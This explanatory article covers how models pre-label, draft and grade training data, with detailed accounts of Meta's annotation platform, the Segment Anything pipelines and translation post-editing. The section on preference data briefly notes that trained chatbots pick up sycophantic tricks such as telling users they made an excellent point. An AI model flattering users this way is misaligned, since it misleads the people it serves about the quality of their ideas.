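# Model pre-labeling and automated quality control in commercial data annotation

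## How training labels are ordered, made and checked

Data annotation is the work of attaching labels, ratings or written answers to raw material such as photographs, documents and chatbot conversations, so that an AI system can learn from them or its developers can test it. In the early 2010s, a label was typically one person's decision about one picture. *Feeding the machine*, an article for The Verge (Dzieza and Field, 2025), describes how thousands of people on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk earned pennies for labeling pictures of cats and dogs. Models now take part at every stage. They fill in labels before a person sees the item (pre-labeling or pre-annotation), draft answers for people to edit, and grade what people submit. What a reader can assume about a "human label" therefore depends on where in this process a model was used and what the person did next.

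### The people and the flow of work

*Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)* (Wang, Stevens and colleagues, 2024), published by Meta, gives an unusually detailed account of the company's own labeling platform. The process starts with researchers or product owners at the company building the model. They supply the raw items and write the labeling guidelines, a manual that describes the task, defines each permitted answer, gives examples and lists the standards for good work. Annotators, who are paid to write, label, rate or edit data, handle most of the items. Auditors are more experienced annotators with extra training in checking other people's work, and they usually earn more. Both groups often work for an outside vendor, although a laboratory can also run its own team. When the work is done, the researchers download the labels in bulk.

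OpenAI's arrangements look broadly similar from the outside. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to describe hundreds of contractors who read a real user's ChatGPT prompt, summarize what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of generated responses under written guides. Before contractors see a conversation, OpenAI runs it through a model that filters out personal details. This model doesn't suggest ratings, but it changes the text contractors read. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss some identifiers and remove too much elsewhere.

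Labels can be delivered slowly or almost immediately. micro1's *Types of pipelines*, a vendor guide, distinguishes three setups. In a traditional project, the laboratory sends a batch of items and receives the labels when the project ends. In an on-demand project, the laboratory keeps its model running so that annotators can converse with it, for example to reproduce a fault that a customer reported. In online labeling, the current version of the model keeps producing new tasks, and the finished labels go back into training almost at once. Errors in the guidelines are therefore more urgent to catch in online labeling than in a traditional project, because the model may learn from them before an auditor finds them.

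### What laboratories order

Most of this work is for post-training, when a laboratory takes a model that has learned from a very large amount of text and teaches it to follow instructions and do particular jobs well.

Demonstration data, the plainest kind of training data, consists of prompts paired with answers for the model to imitate. Laboratories use it for supervised fine-tuning. In the standard method, as Wang and colleagues describe it, either a person or a model can write the answers.

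Preference data records which of two or more responses to the same prompt is better. Models nearly always write the responses, and people judge between them. Comparing two answers is easier than writing a good one, so this data is cheaper per item, but each comparison carries less information. Dzieza and Field call it a crude signal, and models trained on it tend to pick up tricks such as telling users they have made an excellent point.

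A reward model is a model trained on preference data to predict which response people would prefer. Training a chatbot involves far more responses than people could ever judge, so the reward model stands in for them. In the usual formulation it gives each response a score, and the predicted chance that people prefer response A to response B depends on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

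Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that to about 73%. The chatbot then learns to produce responses that score highly. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that gave ChatGPT much of its fluency. Any habit in the annotators' choices, including one they picked up from a model's suggestions, can pass through the reward model into the chatbot.

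A rubric is a list of written criteria that splits one overall judgement of an answer into many small ones. Dzieza and Field give an example from a medical test that OpenAI released, in which a user asks about an unresponsive neighbor. The model earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. People write the rubric, and a person or a model can then apply it to thousands of answers.

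### One item, and three places for a model

Suppose a customer orders a question and a good answer about a photograph of a houseplant with brown leaves. Meta used data of this type to fine-tune a version of Llama 3 that handles images. With no model involved, the annotator types "Why are the leaves turning brown?", writes an answer and submits both. An auditor then grades the answer against a quality rubric, and the platform converts the grades into a score.

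Wang and colleagues describe two ways to calculate it. Under point deduction, the score starts at a maximum M and loses a fixed penalty for each error:

S = M − Σ (penalty for an error type × number of such errors)

Under a grading scale, each criterion has a weight, and the score adds up the weighted grades:

S = Σ (weight × grade given ÷ highest possible grade)

In their example, helpfulness counts for 30%, truthfulness for 30% and harmlessness for 40%. An answer with grades of 3, 2 and 5 out of 5 scores 18 + 12 + 40 = 70%. If the score falls below the researchers' chosen threshold, the platform marks the item REDO, sends it back to the annotator with the feedback and keeps it out of the download. Otherwise the item passes. The result depends heavily on the threshold. If it is set at 70%, the example answer counts as a high-quality label despite its 2 out of 5 for truthfulness.

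Before the annotator starts, a model can fill in tags such as "plant" and "indoors", which are called pre-labels. It can also show how confident it is in each tag, or rank the most likely options on a long list. In one Meta project, annotators classified comments on social media posts. The platform ticked in advance every answer to which the model gave a confidence of at least 0.5, so the annotators' job shifted from choosing answers to confirming them.

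A model can also help while the annotator is working. The annotator types the question about the leaves, presses a button and receives a draft answer within seconds. Meta told its annotators to use the draft as a starting point and not to copy it, and its platform stored both the model's version and the annotator's. The drafts came from an intermediate version of the Llama model that the finished data would train. Wang and colleagues describe this arrangement as common.

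Finally, after submission, a language model called an LLM judge can grade the annotator's answer. It reads the guidelines, the rubric, the item and the answer, then gives a grade on each written criterion and explains it. A judge can read every submission, whereas auditors usually have time for only some of them. Meta's platform tagged every piece of feedback as coming from the judge, an auditor or a researcher.

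These possibilities call for three categories of label:

- An **unassisted label** comes from a person who saw no model output for that decision.
- An **assisted label** is one that a person accepted, changed or wrote after seeing a model's suggestion.
- A **generated label** comes from a model, and no person checked it individually.

Because of the words "for that decision", a label can count as unassisted even when the annotator is looking at model output. An annotator who compares two chatbot responses is judging model output, and the judgement is unassisted as long as no model has proposed a winner. The LLM judge is harder to classify. If the houseplant answer passes at the first attempt, it remains an unassisted label, because the annotator never saw the judge's assessment. If the judge rejects it with an explanation and the annotator rewrites it to suit, the second version is assisted.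 A model can still influence a dataset made up wholly of unassisted labels, because the judge determines which labels are accepted.

The assisted category is also very wide, covering annotators who discarded the draft and started again as well as those who accepted it without reading it. Unassisted work is not necessarily good either. In a survey of 160 US data workers for AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had not been adequately trained. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately.

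### When a suggestion saves time

Speed is the usual reason for pre-labeling, and simple arithmetic shows when to expect it. The annotator has to review every suggestion but fix only some of them. If p is the share that needs fixing, pre-labeling saves time only when

review time + p × fixing time < time from scratch

An item might take 60 seconds to label from scratch, or 20 seconds to review with a model's suggestion and another 50 to fix if the suggestion is wrong. When 3 suggestions in 10 need fixing, the average is 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 35 seconds, which saves 25 seconds per item. When 9 in 10 need fixing, the average is 20 + 0.9 × 50 = 65 seconds, which is slower than labeling from scratch. Pre-labeling breaks even when the share of suggestions that need fixing is p = (60 − 20) ÷ 50 = 0.8.

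On these figures, the model could be wrong three times out of four and still save time. The break-even point drops to two wrong suggestions in three if a bad suggestion is of no use, because the annotator must then start over and spend the full 60 seconds. It drops further when review is slow. An annotator can check a tag at a glance, but checking a draft means reading several paragraphs and verifying the facts in them. In Meta's own trials, pre-labels cut handling time by 12%, while drafts raised it by 23.4%.

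The inequality also makes the strong assumption that annotators find every mistake. If 3 suggestions in 10 are wrong and the annotator notices only half of them, the average time falls to 20 + 0.15 × 50 = 27.5 seconds, compared with the careful annotator's 35, but 15 in every 100 delivered labels are wrong. A manager who looked only at handling times would prefer the less careful annotator, so time savings mean little without a separate measure of accuracy.

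### The vendors and what they sell

Dzieza and Field put laboratories' spending on training data in 2025 at more than $10 billion, a rough figure from investors and industry insiders. About five companies account for most of that spending. Surge AI and Scale AI led the market when chatbots took off. In 2024 Surge reportedly had revenue of over $1 billion, and Scale $870 million. In June 2025 Meta took a 49% stake in Scale and hired its chief executive. Meta's rivals moved their orders elsewhere, though some major laboratories have since returned.

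Newer firms have grown very fast. Mercor started in 2023 as a staffing agency with automated interviews. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that it has a network of more than 5 million experts and that its annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026. Mercor has few customers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, puts its revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, and reports that roughly two thirds of revenue goes to contractors. The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* reports that Handshake, originally a job site for college graduates, has reached nearly $1 billion in gross annualized revenue from AI training, up from $550 million in January. Chinese laboratories also buy from American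 vendors. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate of about $500 million a year for the six largest.

The workforce has changed along with the orders. As chatbots improved, only a doctor could tell whether their medical advice was good, and vendors began to recruit doctors, lawyers, bankers and engineers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that such professionals earn $150 an hour or more, compared with a median of $15 in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey. They spend much of their time writing rubrics. Each rubric can take ten hours or more, according to workers who spoke to Dzieza and Field, and laboratories order tens to hundreds of thousands of them for a training run. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes the same shift in China, from tagging toward tasks, simulated software environments and automatic checks. It adds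 that buyers there have started to test whether purchased data improves their models, and have blacklisted vendors whose data was poor.

A model's help is more tempting on long, expensive tasks, because a usable draft could save hours instead of seconds. Dzieza (2026), in a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 workers, writes that all data companies ban the people they pay from using AI, since verified human expertise is the product. The ban covers a chatbot that an annotator opens in another window, but a vendor or laboratory can still build pre-labels, drafts or a judge into the official tool.

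How often they do so is hard to find out. Dzieza and Field note that AI companies closely guard the details of their training methods, and contracts bind annotators to secrecy too. Dzieza's interviewees knew their projects by codename and their customer as "the client", and those who learned the customer's name could not tell even their colleagues. Vendors disclose that they use automation more readily than where they use it. Labelbox's product page, *Accelerate GenAI innovation with advanced multimodal, multi-turn model evaluation*, offers "AI-assisted data preparation" together with ranking and rewriting by human experts. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes that the company spends three times as much on running models as on employee salaries, but gives no breakdown. The money could be going to job interviews, checks on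 submitted work or something else. 硅星人Pro also relays reports from unnamed sources that experts have lent their names to synthetic data. If those experts did not check each item, the buyers paid for expert work and received generated labels.

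## Image labeling: from hand-drawn boxes to Segment Anything

Vendors seldom disclose where they use models, but Meta has published detailed accounts of how it labeled images and videos for three generations of its Segment Anything models. These accounts and earlier academic work show how the annotator's job changed from drawing outlines to correcting a model's outlines, then to accepting or rejecting them, and finally to handling only the cases that the models got wrong.

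An image label can mark an object's position more or less precisely. A bounding box is a rectangle that fits tightly around the object. A polygon follows the outline with short straight lines, and a segmentation mask covers exactly the pixels that belong to the object. Researchers usually compare two boxes or two masks by their intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both cover ÷ area that at least one covers

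Two identical masks have an IoU of 1, or 100%, and two that don't overlap have an IoU of 0.

### From drawing to checking

Drawing boxes by hand is slow. Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2016), in *We don't need no bounding-boxes*, put the time at 26 seconds per box, or 42 with quality control. Their figures come from the labeling of ImageNet, a large photo collection researchers used to train and compare object detectors.

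Interactive tools reduced the work by letting a model finish what a person had started. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) describes an early example, Crayons, from 2003. Users painted over a few areas of a picture, looked at how the software classified the rest, and painted over its mistakes. In a test with ten users, they finished in three to four minutes with an algorithm that updated slowly but generalized well, and needed more than ten minutes with one that updated faster but generalized less well. Interactive polygon tools later applied the same idea to outlines. The model places the corner points, and the annotator drags any that are misplaced. With all these tools, the annotator still decides the final shape of the label.

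Papadopoulos and colleagues removed the need to draw boxes. They started with 3,550 photographs whose labels said only what was in the picture, such as "dog". An algorithm predicted a box around the named object and got it right in 43% of images. An annotator then saw the predicted box and was told to press one key if its IoU with the real object was at least 0.5 and another if it wasn't. Each answer took 1.6 seconds on average.

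The software retrained the detector using only the boxes that annotators accepted. When they rejected a box, it discarded every other candidate that overlapped heavily with it, because the object had to be somewhere else, and proposed the best remaining candidate. After 5.8 hours of human work, the box was right in 83% of images. Drawing all the boxes by hand would have taken between 33 and 53 hours. A detector trained on the verified boxes scored 45% on the standard accuracy measure, compared with 51% for one trained on hand-drawn boxes. A detector trained only on the boxes people could draw in 5.8 hours would have scored 30% to 33%.

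The researchers also tried a more informative question, in which annotators said whether a wrong box showed only part of the object, included too much background, did both or missed the object completely. Each answer took 2.4 seconds. This method required fewer rounds, but it took 7.7 hours in total and gave a slightly worse result, so the plain yes-or-no question was more efficient.

An accepted box is less certain to be accurate than a drawn one. The threshold allows quite loose boxes, and 14.8% of the yes answers were wrong even by that standard. Nearly half of all mistakes involved objects that filled less than a tenth of the image.

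### Segment Anything: clicking on objects, then filling gaps

With Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), an annotator clicks on an object, such as a dog, and a mask outlining it appears about 50 milliseconds later. If the mask includes some of the carpet, another click removes that part. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta used successive versions of the model to collect its training data in three stages.

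In the first stage, professional annotators clicked on objects and refined the masks with a digital brush and eraser. Meta retrained the model six times as they worked, and the average time per mask fell from 34 to 14 seconds. Mintun and colleagues calculate that 14 seconds is 6.5 times faster than for COCO, an older dataset of outlined objects, which implies about 90 seconds per mask there. The annotators produced 4.3 million masks on 120,000 images. Small and awkward objects were probably underrepresented, because Meta had told the annotators to start with the most prominent objects and encouraged them to move on when a mask took more than 30 seconds.

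The second stage addressed that gap by having the model fill in the masks it was confident about and annotators add whatever was missing. This produced another 5.9 million masks on 180,000 images. The average time per human mask went back up to 34 seconds, even though the model had improved, because annotators were now labeling mainly the harder objects. The number of masks per image, including the model's, rose from 44 to 72. Seconds per human label is therefore no longer a good measure of how much time a model saves once it handles the easy items.

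In the third stage, the model generated every mask without annotators. The software placed a grid of 1,024 points on each image and prompted the model to outline the objects at each point. It kept a mask if the model predicted that the mask was accurate and if the outline barely moved when the software adjusted the cutoff for including a pixel. It then removed duplicates. This produced 1.1 billion masks on 11 million images, which would have taken people about 4.3 million hours to make at 14 seconds per mask. The dataset that Meta released, SA-1B, contains only these generated labels, which came from a model trained on assisted labels.

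To test the masks' quality, Meta asked its annotators to improve every mask in a random sample of 500 images, about 50,000 masks. For 94% of them, the original and improved versions had an IoU above 90%. Mintun and colleagues compare this with earlier estimates that two people's masks of the same object have an IoU of 85% to 91%. The comparison favors the model because Meta's annotators started with its masks and edited them using the same model, so they could easily leave a plausible but slightly wrong edge alone, whereas two people who start from nothing have no shared outline. The figure also excludes objects the model missed, since they had no mask to compare.

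### SAM 2: following an object through a video

Labeling video takes much more work than labeling a single image because the annotator needs a mask for the same object in every frame. Meta calls this series of masks a masklet. *SAM 2* (2024) describes three phases of data collection, each with more help from the model.

| Phase | Annotator's task | Seconds per frame | Frames edited | Clicks per clicked frame | Masklets collected |
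|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outline the object in every frame with SAM's help | 37.8 | 100% | 4.80 | 16,000 |
| 2 | Outline it once, let a model carry the mask forward, redraw it where it goes wrong | 7.4 | 23% | 3.61 | 63,500 |
| 3 | As in phase 2, but fix errors with a few clicks instead of redrawing | 4.5 | 19% | 2.68 | 197,000 |

The work became 8.4 times faster. To check quality, Meta compared the masks with the careful frame-by-frame masks from phase 1. In phase 3, 89.1% had an IoU above 0.75, including 100% for large objects but only 72.8% for small ones. Part of that gap exists because an error of a few pixels lowers IoU more on a small object, but small objects also accounted for a large share of the mistakes that Papadopoulos and colleagues' annotators made.

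A separate group of annotators then judged each masklet. They sent back those that lost track of the object and rejected any whose target had no clear boundary. The model also proposed masklets by itself, and the same group reviewed them and added the ones they accepted to the dataset. Meta had annotators fix a sample of the rejected ones, which showed where the model failed. The released dataset has 190,900 manual masklets and 451,700 automatic ones.

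The word "automatic" therefore means different things in the two datasets. In SA-1B, it refers to masks that no person checked individually, while in the SAM 2 dataset it refers to assisted labels, since a person accepted each automatic masklet. For the SAM 2 validation and test videos, Meta returned to the slow method of phase 1 to avoid measuring SAM 2 against labels it had influenced. Those labels were still partly assisted, because the original SAM had helped to draw them.

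Studies in specialist fields report similar time savings. For surgical videos, *SurgSLOT* (2025) reports 3 masks per minute by hand and 26 with a model that carried masks from frame to frame. *Promptable Foundation Models for SAR Remote Sensing* (2026) timed an expert outlining snow avalanches in radar images. Manual outlines took one to three minutes, and assisted ones took 5 to 30 seconds. In a matched comparison on 25 images, the median speedup was 60%. Sporring also cites a physician who outlined 933 hearts in CT scans with a model that learned from the physician's corrections. The last ten took an average of 122 seconds each, compared with 421 seconds by hand. The avalanche and heart figures each come from a single expert, so they are weak evidence of how much time a typical annotator would save.

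### SAM 3: people handle the failures

The first two models outline an object that the user has pointed to. SAM 3, released in November 2025, takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and has to find every matching object. This makes labeling harder, because a perfect outline of one bus is still an incomplete label if there are two more buses down the street. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe the process that Meta built for it:

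1. A model writes a caption for the image, and another extracts noun phrases from it.
2. A segmentation model proposes a mask for each object that seems to match a phrase.
3. In mask verification, a checker accepts or rejects each mask. The mask has to match the phrase and have a good outline.
4. In exhaustivity verification, a checker looks at the accepted masks and decides whether any matching object is still missing.
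5. If something is missing, an annotator adds, removes or edits masks by hand, using the original SAM. Where objects are too crowded to separate, one mask can cover the group.

Each task pairs one image with one phrase. Many phrases name objects that aren't in the image, to teach the model not to produce masks for them. For a picture of a gray Siamese cat, the software might suggest "tabby cat" or "Chihuahua". It keeps such a phrase only if the current version of SAM 3 wrongly produces a mask for it, and the correct label is then no mask. Phrases for absent objects make up 88.5% of the pairs in SA-Co/HQ, the high-quality image dataset this process produced.

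In phase 1, people did all the checking, and Meta collected 4.3 million image-phrase pairs. In phase 2, models trained on those people's decisions took over much of the checking, and Meta added 122 million pairs. In phase 3, Meta added 19.5 million more, concentrating on rare concepts, crowded scenes and new types of image. The amount of work grew less than these totals suggest. Phase 2 covered only twice as many images as phase 1 (2.4 million against 1.2 million), but it had about 50 phrases per image instead of fewer than 4, and most of those phrases needed no mask.

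### How accept and reject decisions trained the AI verifiers

The checkers that replaced people in phase 2 are versions of Llama 3.2, a Meta language model that can also read images. Meta calls them AI verifiers. Carion and colleagues trained them by turning each human decision into a multiple-choice question, with the annotator's choice as the correct answer. For mask verification, the model receives a wide view of the image with a box around the object, a close-up with the mask highlighted, and a shortened version of the annotators' guidelines. It then chooses among five options. Exhaustivity questions work the same way, with boxes around all the accepted objects and six options.

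Masks that annotators added by hand during the correction step served as further examples of good masks, and finished jobs as further examples of complete sets. Meta first trained one model on more than 200 million examples from both tasks, then trained it further on about 10 million high-quality human decisions to make two specialized verifiers.

Carion and colleagues compared the AI verifiers with people on items that several annotators had judged. They set aside one annotator's answer, treated the majority view of the others as correct, and scored both that annotator and the model against it. On mask verification, people averaged 75% and the AI verifier 77.7%. On exhaustivity, people averaged 81.8% and the verifier 81.1%.

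"Human accuracy" here means agreeing with the majority about as often as one more annotator would. A model trained on many people's decisions can do slightly better than an individual on this test, because it learns the typical judgment without one person's quirks. The test can't detect mistakes that most annotators share. A model can also match human accuracy and still make many errors, since the verifiers disagreed with the majority on about one item in five. When a different person checks each batch, some of those errors are likely to be random, but a single verifier may make the same error on every similar image.

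On a new type of image, the mask verifier usually did as well as people from the start, but the exhaustivity verifier usually did worse until Meta trained it on a few thousand examples from the new domain.

SA-Co/HQ contains some labels that people verified and others that only AI verifiers approved, so a buyer or researcher can't infer from "HQ" that a person checked a particular mask. The examples people reviewed also weren't representative of the data. Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), a company post that includes the original SAM 3 announcement, explains that the AI annotators filter out easy examples so that people can concentrate on those where the model fails. If SAM 3 misses an object and the exhaustivity verifier wrongly approves the label, that label never reaches the correction step.

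Meta also ran the process without people, producing a synthetic dataset of 39 million images and 1.4 billion masks. A later section covers how this dataset affected the models trained on it.

### What the verifiers saved

Carion and colleagues timed four ways of labeling the same image-phrase pairs. The phrases were about food and drink, a subject that the SAM 3 model and verifiers used in this test had not been trained on. The average in the last column assumes that 88.5% of phrases name something absent from the image, as in SA-Co/HQ.

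| Method | Seconds if object is present | Seconds if object is absent | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator starts from the phrase alone | 236 | 71 | 90 |
| Annotator starts from SAM 3's masks | 205 | 70 | 86 |
| People do both checks, then correct | 207 | 30 | 50 |
| AI verifiers do both checks, people correct | 152 | 6 | 23 |

Giving annotators the model's masks saved 4 seconds on average. Splitting the job into two quick checks and a correction saved another 36 seconds, all of it on objects that weren't in the image, because an annotator could reject "tabby cat" during the checks without opening the drawing tool. Having AI verifiers do the checks saved a further 27 seconds. Most of the gain therefore came from how Meta divided the work and automated the checks, and very little came from the pre-labels.

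Meta advertises its system as about 5 times faster than people when the object is absent and 36% faster when it is present. Those figures compare the last two rows, so the people were already working with SAM 3's masks in Meta's staged process. The system is about 12 times faster for absent objects and 55% faster for present ones than an annotator who starts from the phrase alone.

The average also depends heavily on the mix of phrases. With Meta's mix, the full system is almost four times as fast as starting from the phrase, but it would be only about twice as fast if half the phrases named something present. The subject also affects speed. Annotators had to look up unfamiliar foods before they could say whether one was in the picture, which is why an absent object could take more than a minute. Carion and colleagues conclude that quality was similar across the four methods, but they infer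 this from the verifiers' accuracy scores.

### Slower but more complete on video

On video, annotators worked more slowly when they started from the model's proposals. Carion and colleagues gave annotators clips paired with phrases for objects that appeared in them. Those who started from the phrase alone took an average of 2,307 seconds per pair, or about 38 minutes. Those who checked and corrected the model's masklets took 3,221 seconds, about 40% longer. They also produced 9% more masklets, 1,860 against 1,700, but even per masklet the assisted method took about 27% longer.

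The large speedup in SAM 2 came from a different task, in which annotators followed one object they had already picked out. In the SAM 3 trial, they had to find every object that matched a phrase. With pre-labeling, that meant reviewing every proposed masklet across the clip, removing the wrong ones, repairing others and then looking for anything still missing, which took longer than starting from scratch.

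Carion and colleagues attribute the extra masklets to the proposals, which drew annotators' attention to possible objects. If the additional objects are real, the model made the labels more complete, though labeling took more effort. That effort could be worthwhile, because a missed object trains the next model to treat that area as empty. However, the comparison counts masklets without an independent record of how many objects each clip contained, so some of the additions could be doubtful objects that annotators accepted because the model had suggested them.

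Meta still kept people involved in all its SAM 3 video data, which contains 52,500 videos and 467,000 masklets. It also directed them toward crowded clips where the model was likely to lose track of objects. The March 2026 update, SAM 3.1, roughly doubles the model's speed on videos with a moderate number of objects. This lowers computing costs, but annotators still have to watch the clips.

### Why masks suit this method, and where it fails

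Masks are unusually easy to check. The software lays the mask over the photograph, so the annotator can immediately see that a leg is missing or a strip of background is included, usually without outside information. Errors are also quick to fix, because a click or brush stroke changes only one part of the mask.

A missed object is much harder to notice than an incorrect mask, because there is nothing on the screen to inspect, and this affects which model is best for pre-labeling. *IndoorCrowd* (2026) tested three automatic methods on footage of people indoors. In the most crowded scene, SAM 3 marked 3,596 people where annotators had found 2,128, and only 52% of its detections were correct. An annotator would have to delete about 1,700 false detections and add about 260 people. The paper still recommends SAM 3 for pre-labeling, because the more cautious methods missed more people and a false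 detection is easy to remove. Most of the corrections concerned which people were marked, because the masks needed little work once the model had found the right person.

Masks can also need more correction when there are several objects to mark. *Affordance2Action* (2026) audited masks of object parts that a robot could grasp or use. When a label covered several instances, reviewers corrected 30.2% of 500 masks. They also had to count the regions that the model had missed, which they couldn't do with accept and reject buttons alone.

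Annotators can also disagree because a phrase is ambiguous, even when they see the image clearly. "Mouse" could mean an animal or a computer accessory, and people may disagree about whether a mirror includes its frame or what counts as "large". Carion and colleagues had three annotators label the same items independently, using the original SAM but without seeing SAM 3's masks. They scored agreement out of 100, counting both whether the object was present and how well the masks matched. Two annotators picked at random scored 55.5, and the most similar pair for each item scored 76.2.

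Because annotators disagree this much, a single accepted mask may reflect only one reasonable reading of the phrase. Meta therefore keeps all three annotators' versions in its test set where it has them, and scores a model against whichever one its output matches best. Under this lenient scoring, SAM 3 scored 54.0 alone and 62.3 with both AI verifiers, while people scored 72.8. For training data, Meta let annotators reject vague phrases or say they were unsure. The remaining labels are more consistent, partly because this leaves out cases on which people would have disagreed.

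Labels on specialist images are not easy to check. Meta acknowledges that SAM 3 performs poorly on terms such as "platelet" without further training on examples. An annotator without medical training can see whether a mask fits a shape in a microscope image but may not know whether the shape is a platelet.

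## Translation: what decades of correcting machine output showed

Mistakes in a fluent sentence are easier to miss than mistakes in an outline, which are often visible at a glance. Translators have the longest experience of looking for mistakes in fluent text. In machine translation post-editing, a translator corrects a machine's draft against the source text. This practice began to replace translation from scratch in the 2000s and became standard for many types of content in the 2010s, according to *Post-editing (human translation)*, an entry in Machine Translate's online guide. "Human translation" now often means post-edited text, so the translation trade faced this ambiguity well before data vendors faced it with "human label".

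### Time, keystrokes and edit rate

To measure effort, researchers time the translator, log keystrokes and pauses, or compare the draft with the finished text. The standard comparison is the human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER), which counts the fewest edits that would turn one into the other:

HTER = (words inserted + words deleted + words replaced + phrases moved) ÷ words in the finished text

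Green, Heer and Manning (2013), in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, show a translator correcting Google Translate's French version of "The latter may range from loss of train of thought":

- Draft: *Celui-ci peut aller de la perte d'un train de la pensée*
- Finished text: *Ceux-ci peuvent aller de la perte du fil de la pensée*

The draft uses the word for a railway train, but French speakers lose the thread (*fil*) of their thoughts. The translator replaced four words, and the finished text has 11, so the edit rate is 4 ÷ 11, or 36%. Two of the edits fix nonsense and the other two change a singular to a plural, but the formula weights all four equally.

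The rate measures how much of the draft survived, not how hard the translator worked. Daems, De Clercq and Macken (2017), in *Translationese and Post-editese*, make this point about translators who delete the draft and then type something very close to it. A translator who spends five minutes confirming a technical term and leaves it unchanged scores zero, the same as one who never read the sentence.

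Zero scores, where the editor changes nothing, can be very common. In two public datasets used to train translation models in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024), editors had left unchanged 6.4% of German drafts of Wikipedia text and 56.7% of Russian drafts of Microsoft Office text. The rate also varies by language. *DivEMT* (2022) found that about 25% of Google Translate's Dutch and Italian sentences needed no changes, compared with 3% of its Ukrainian and Vietnamese ones.

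### Controlled trials of speed and quality

Green and colleagues hired 48 translators, 16 each for Arabic, French and German, to translate 27 sentences from English Wikipedia. Each translator translated some sentences with a Google Translate draft already in the text box and the rest without one, arranged at random. Workers on Mechanical Turk then compared the translations of each sentence in pairs, with three judgements per pair.

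The drafts made translators faster in all three languages. The judges also ranked the post-edited versions higher in all three, although the evidence was weaker for German. The benefit varied a lot between translators, and Green and colleagues report that six of the German translators were faster on average without a draft. Because the judges saw one sentence at a time, the trial didn't test whether whole documents read equally well.

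The activity logs show that translators starting from scratch read, then typed, then revised. When they had a draft, they mixed these phases, typed less, and paused less often but for longer. Although they could delete the draft, their finished sentences were much closer to Google's suggestions than the unassisted translations were. Psychologists call this influence of a suggestion on someone's judgement anchoring.

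Green and colleagues report whether the time savings were statistically significant and give no percentage, but the earlier trials they review suggest the range. At Adobe, post-editing cut translation time by 22% to 51% on a small job and by 40% to 45% on one of about 200,000 words. The software company Autodesk found fewer errors in post-edited text, while Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, found time savings but more errors from every translator. In a study from 1989–90, translators who post-edited on a computer screen took 20% longer than those who worked unaided, though having to describe their thoughts aloud throughout slowed them down.

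Newer systems produce much better drafts, but a better draft doesn't guarantee a better result. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021) tested 13 sources of drafts with 15 professional post-editors and then had the results revised. Draft quality was still weakly correlated with how much the revisers changed. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), a comparison on specialized texts, DeepL produced the best raw translations, but evaluators gave post-edits of Systran's drafts a higher average score (89.7 against 84.5). Experts in natural language processing produced better post-edits than translators did. Poor drafts from a third system, eTranslation, seemed to lower the quality of the translators' work but not the experts'. Subject knowledge may therefore do more than translation skill to protect an editor's work from a bad draft.

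### Light editing, full editing and pay

Customers can order two levels of post-editing. Light post-editing makes a text understandable and is usually meant for internal use. Full post-editing aims for the quality of a translation made from scratch.

ISO 18587, an international standard published in 2017, sets requirements for full post-editing. Editors must check that nothing is missing or added, correct the grammar and terminology, and restructure sentences whose meaning is unclear. They need qualifications similar to a translator's, such as a degree in translation or five years of full-time experience. The standard also recommends keeping as much of the machine's output as possible, so a translation can meet the standard and still consist largely of the machine's wording.

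Agencies often pay for post-editing by the hour or at a reduced rate per word, but some set the fee afterwards according to how much the translator changed. Suppose a complete rewrite of the French sentence above earns $1 and the fee is proportional to the edit rate. The translator earns 36 cents for the four corrections. Replacing *aller* with *varier*, which means nearly the same thing here, takes a second and raises the fee to 45 cents. A translator who checks a draft carefully and finds no mistakes earns nothing. Neither pay by edit distance nor a flat rate per word depends on whether the translator found the errors. The first rewards small, needless edits, and the second rewards accepting the draft quickly.

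### Post-editese

Trials that count errors can miss subtler differences in language. Researchers use the word "post-editese" for features that distinguish post-edited texts from translations made from scratch. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, looked for them in three datasets covering five pairings of source and target language, using four measures:

- **Lexical variety** is the number of different words divided by the total number of words.
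- **Lexical density** is the share of words that carry content (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs).
- **Length ratio** is the difference in length between the translation and its source, divided by the length of the source.
- **Perplexity difference** compares the order of word types, such as noun or verb, with what is typical in each language. Perplexity is how unexpected a sequence is to a statistical model, and Toral subtracted the translation's perplexity under a model of the target language from its perplexity under a model of the source language. A low result means that the grammar resembles the source language.

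| Measure | Post-edits compared with translations from scratch, all datasets | Chinese to English news only |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical variety | 1.2% to 4.8% lower | 4.8% lower |
| Lexical density | 0.5% to 4.3% lower | 0.5% lower |
| Length ratio | 38.5% lower to 6.7% higher | 9.9% lower |
| Perplexity difference | 2.0% to 13.8% lower | 3.3% lower |

Raw machine translations had even less lexical variety than the post-edits. Toral's explanation is that the systems favor the most common translations of a phrase, and that editors restore only some of the variety because the draft constrains them.

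Two of the datasets have flaws that could distort the comparison. In one, professionals did the post-editing, but volunteers may have made many of the translations from scratch. In another, the source texts were themselves translations from Czech, and the human translators had worked from the Czech originals. Only the Chinese-to-English news articles avoid both problems, so they are the best evidence in the table. However, the software that labeled word types was less accurate for Chinese. These articles had received full post-editing, so editing to a high standard didn't remove the difference in vocabulary.

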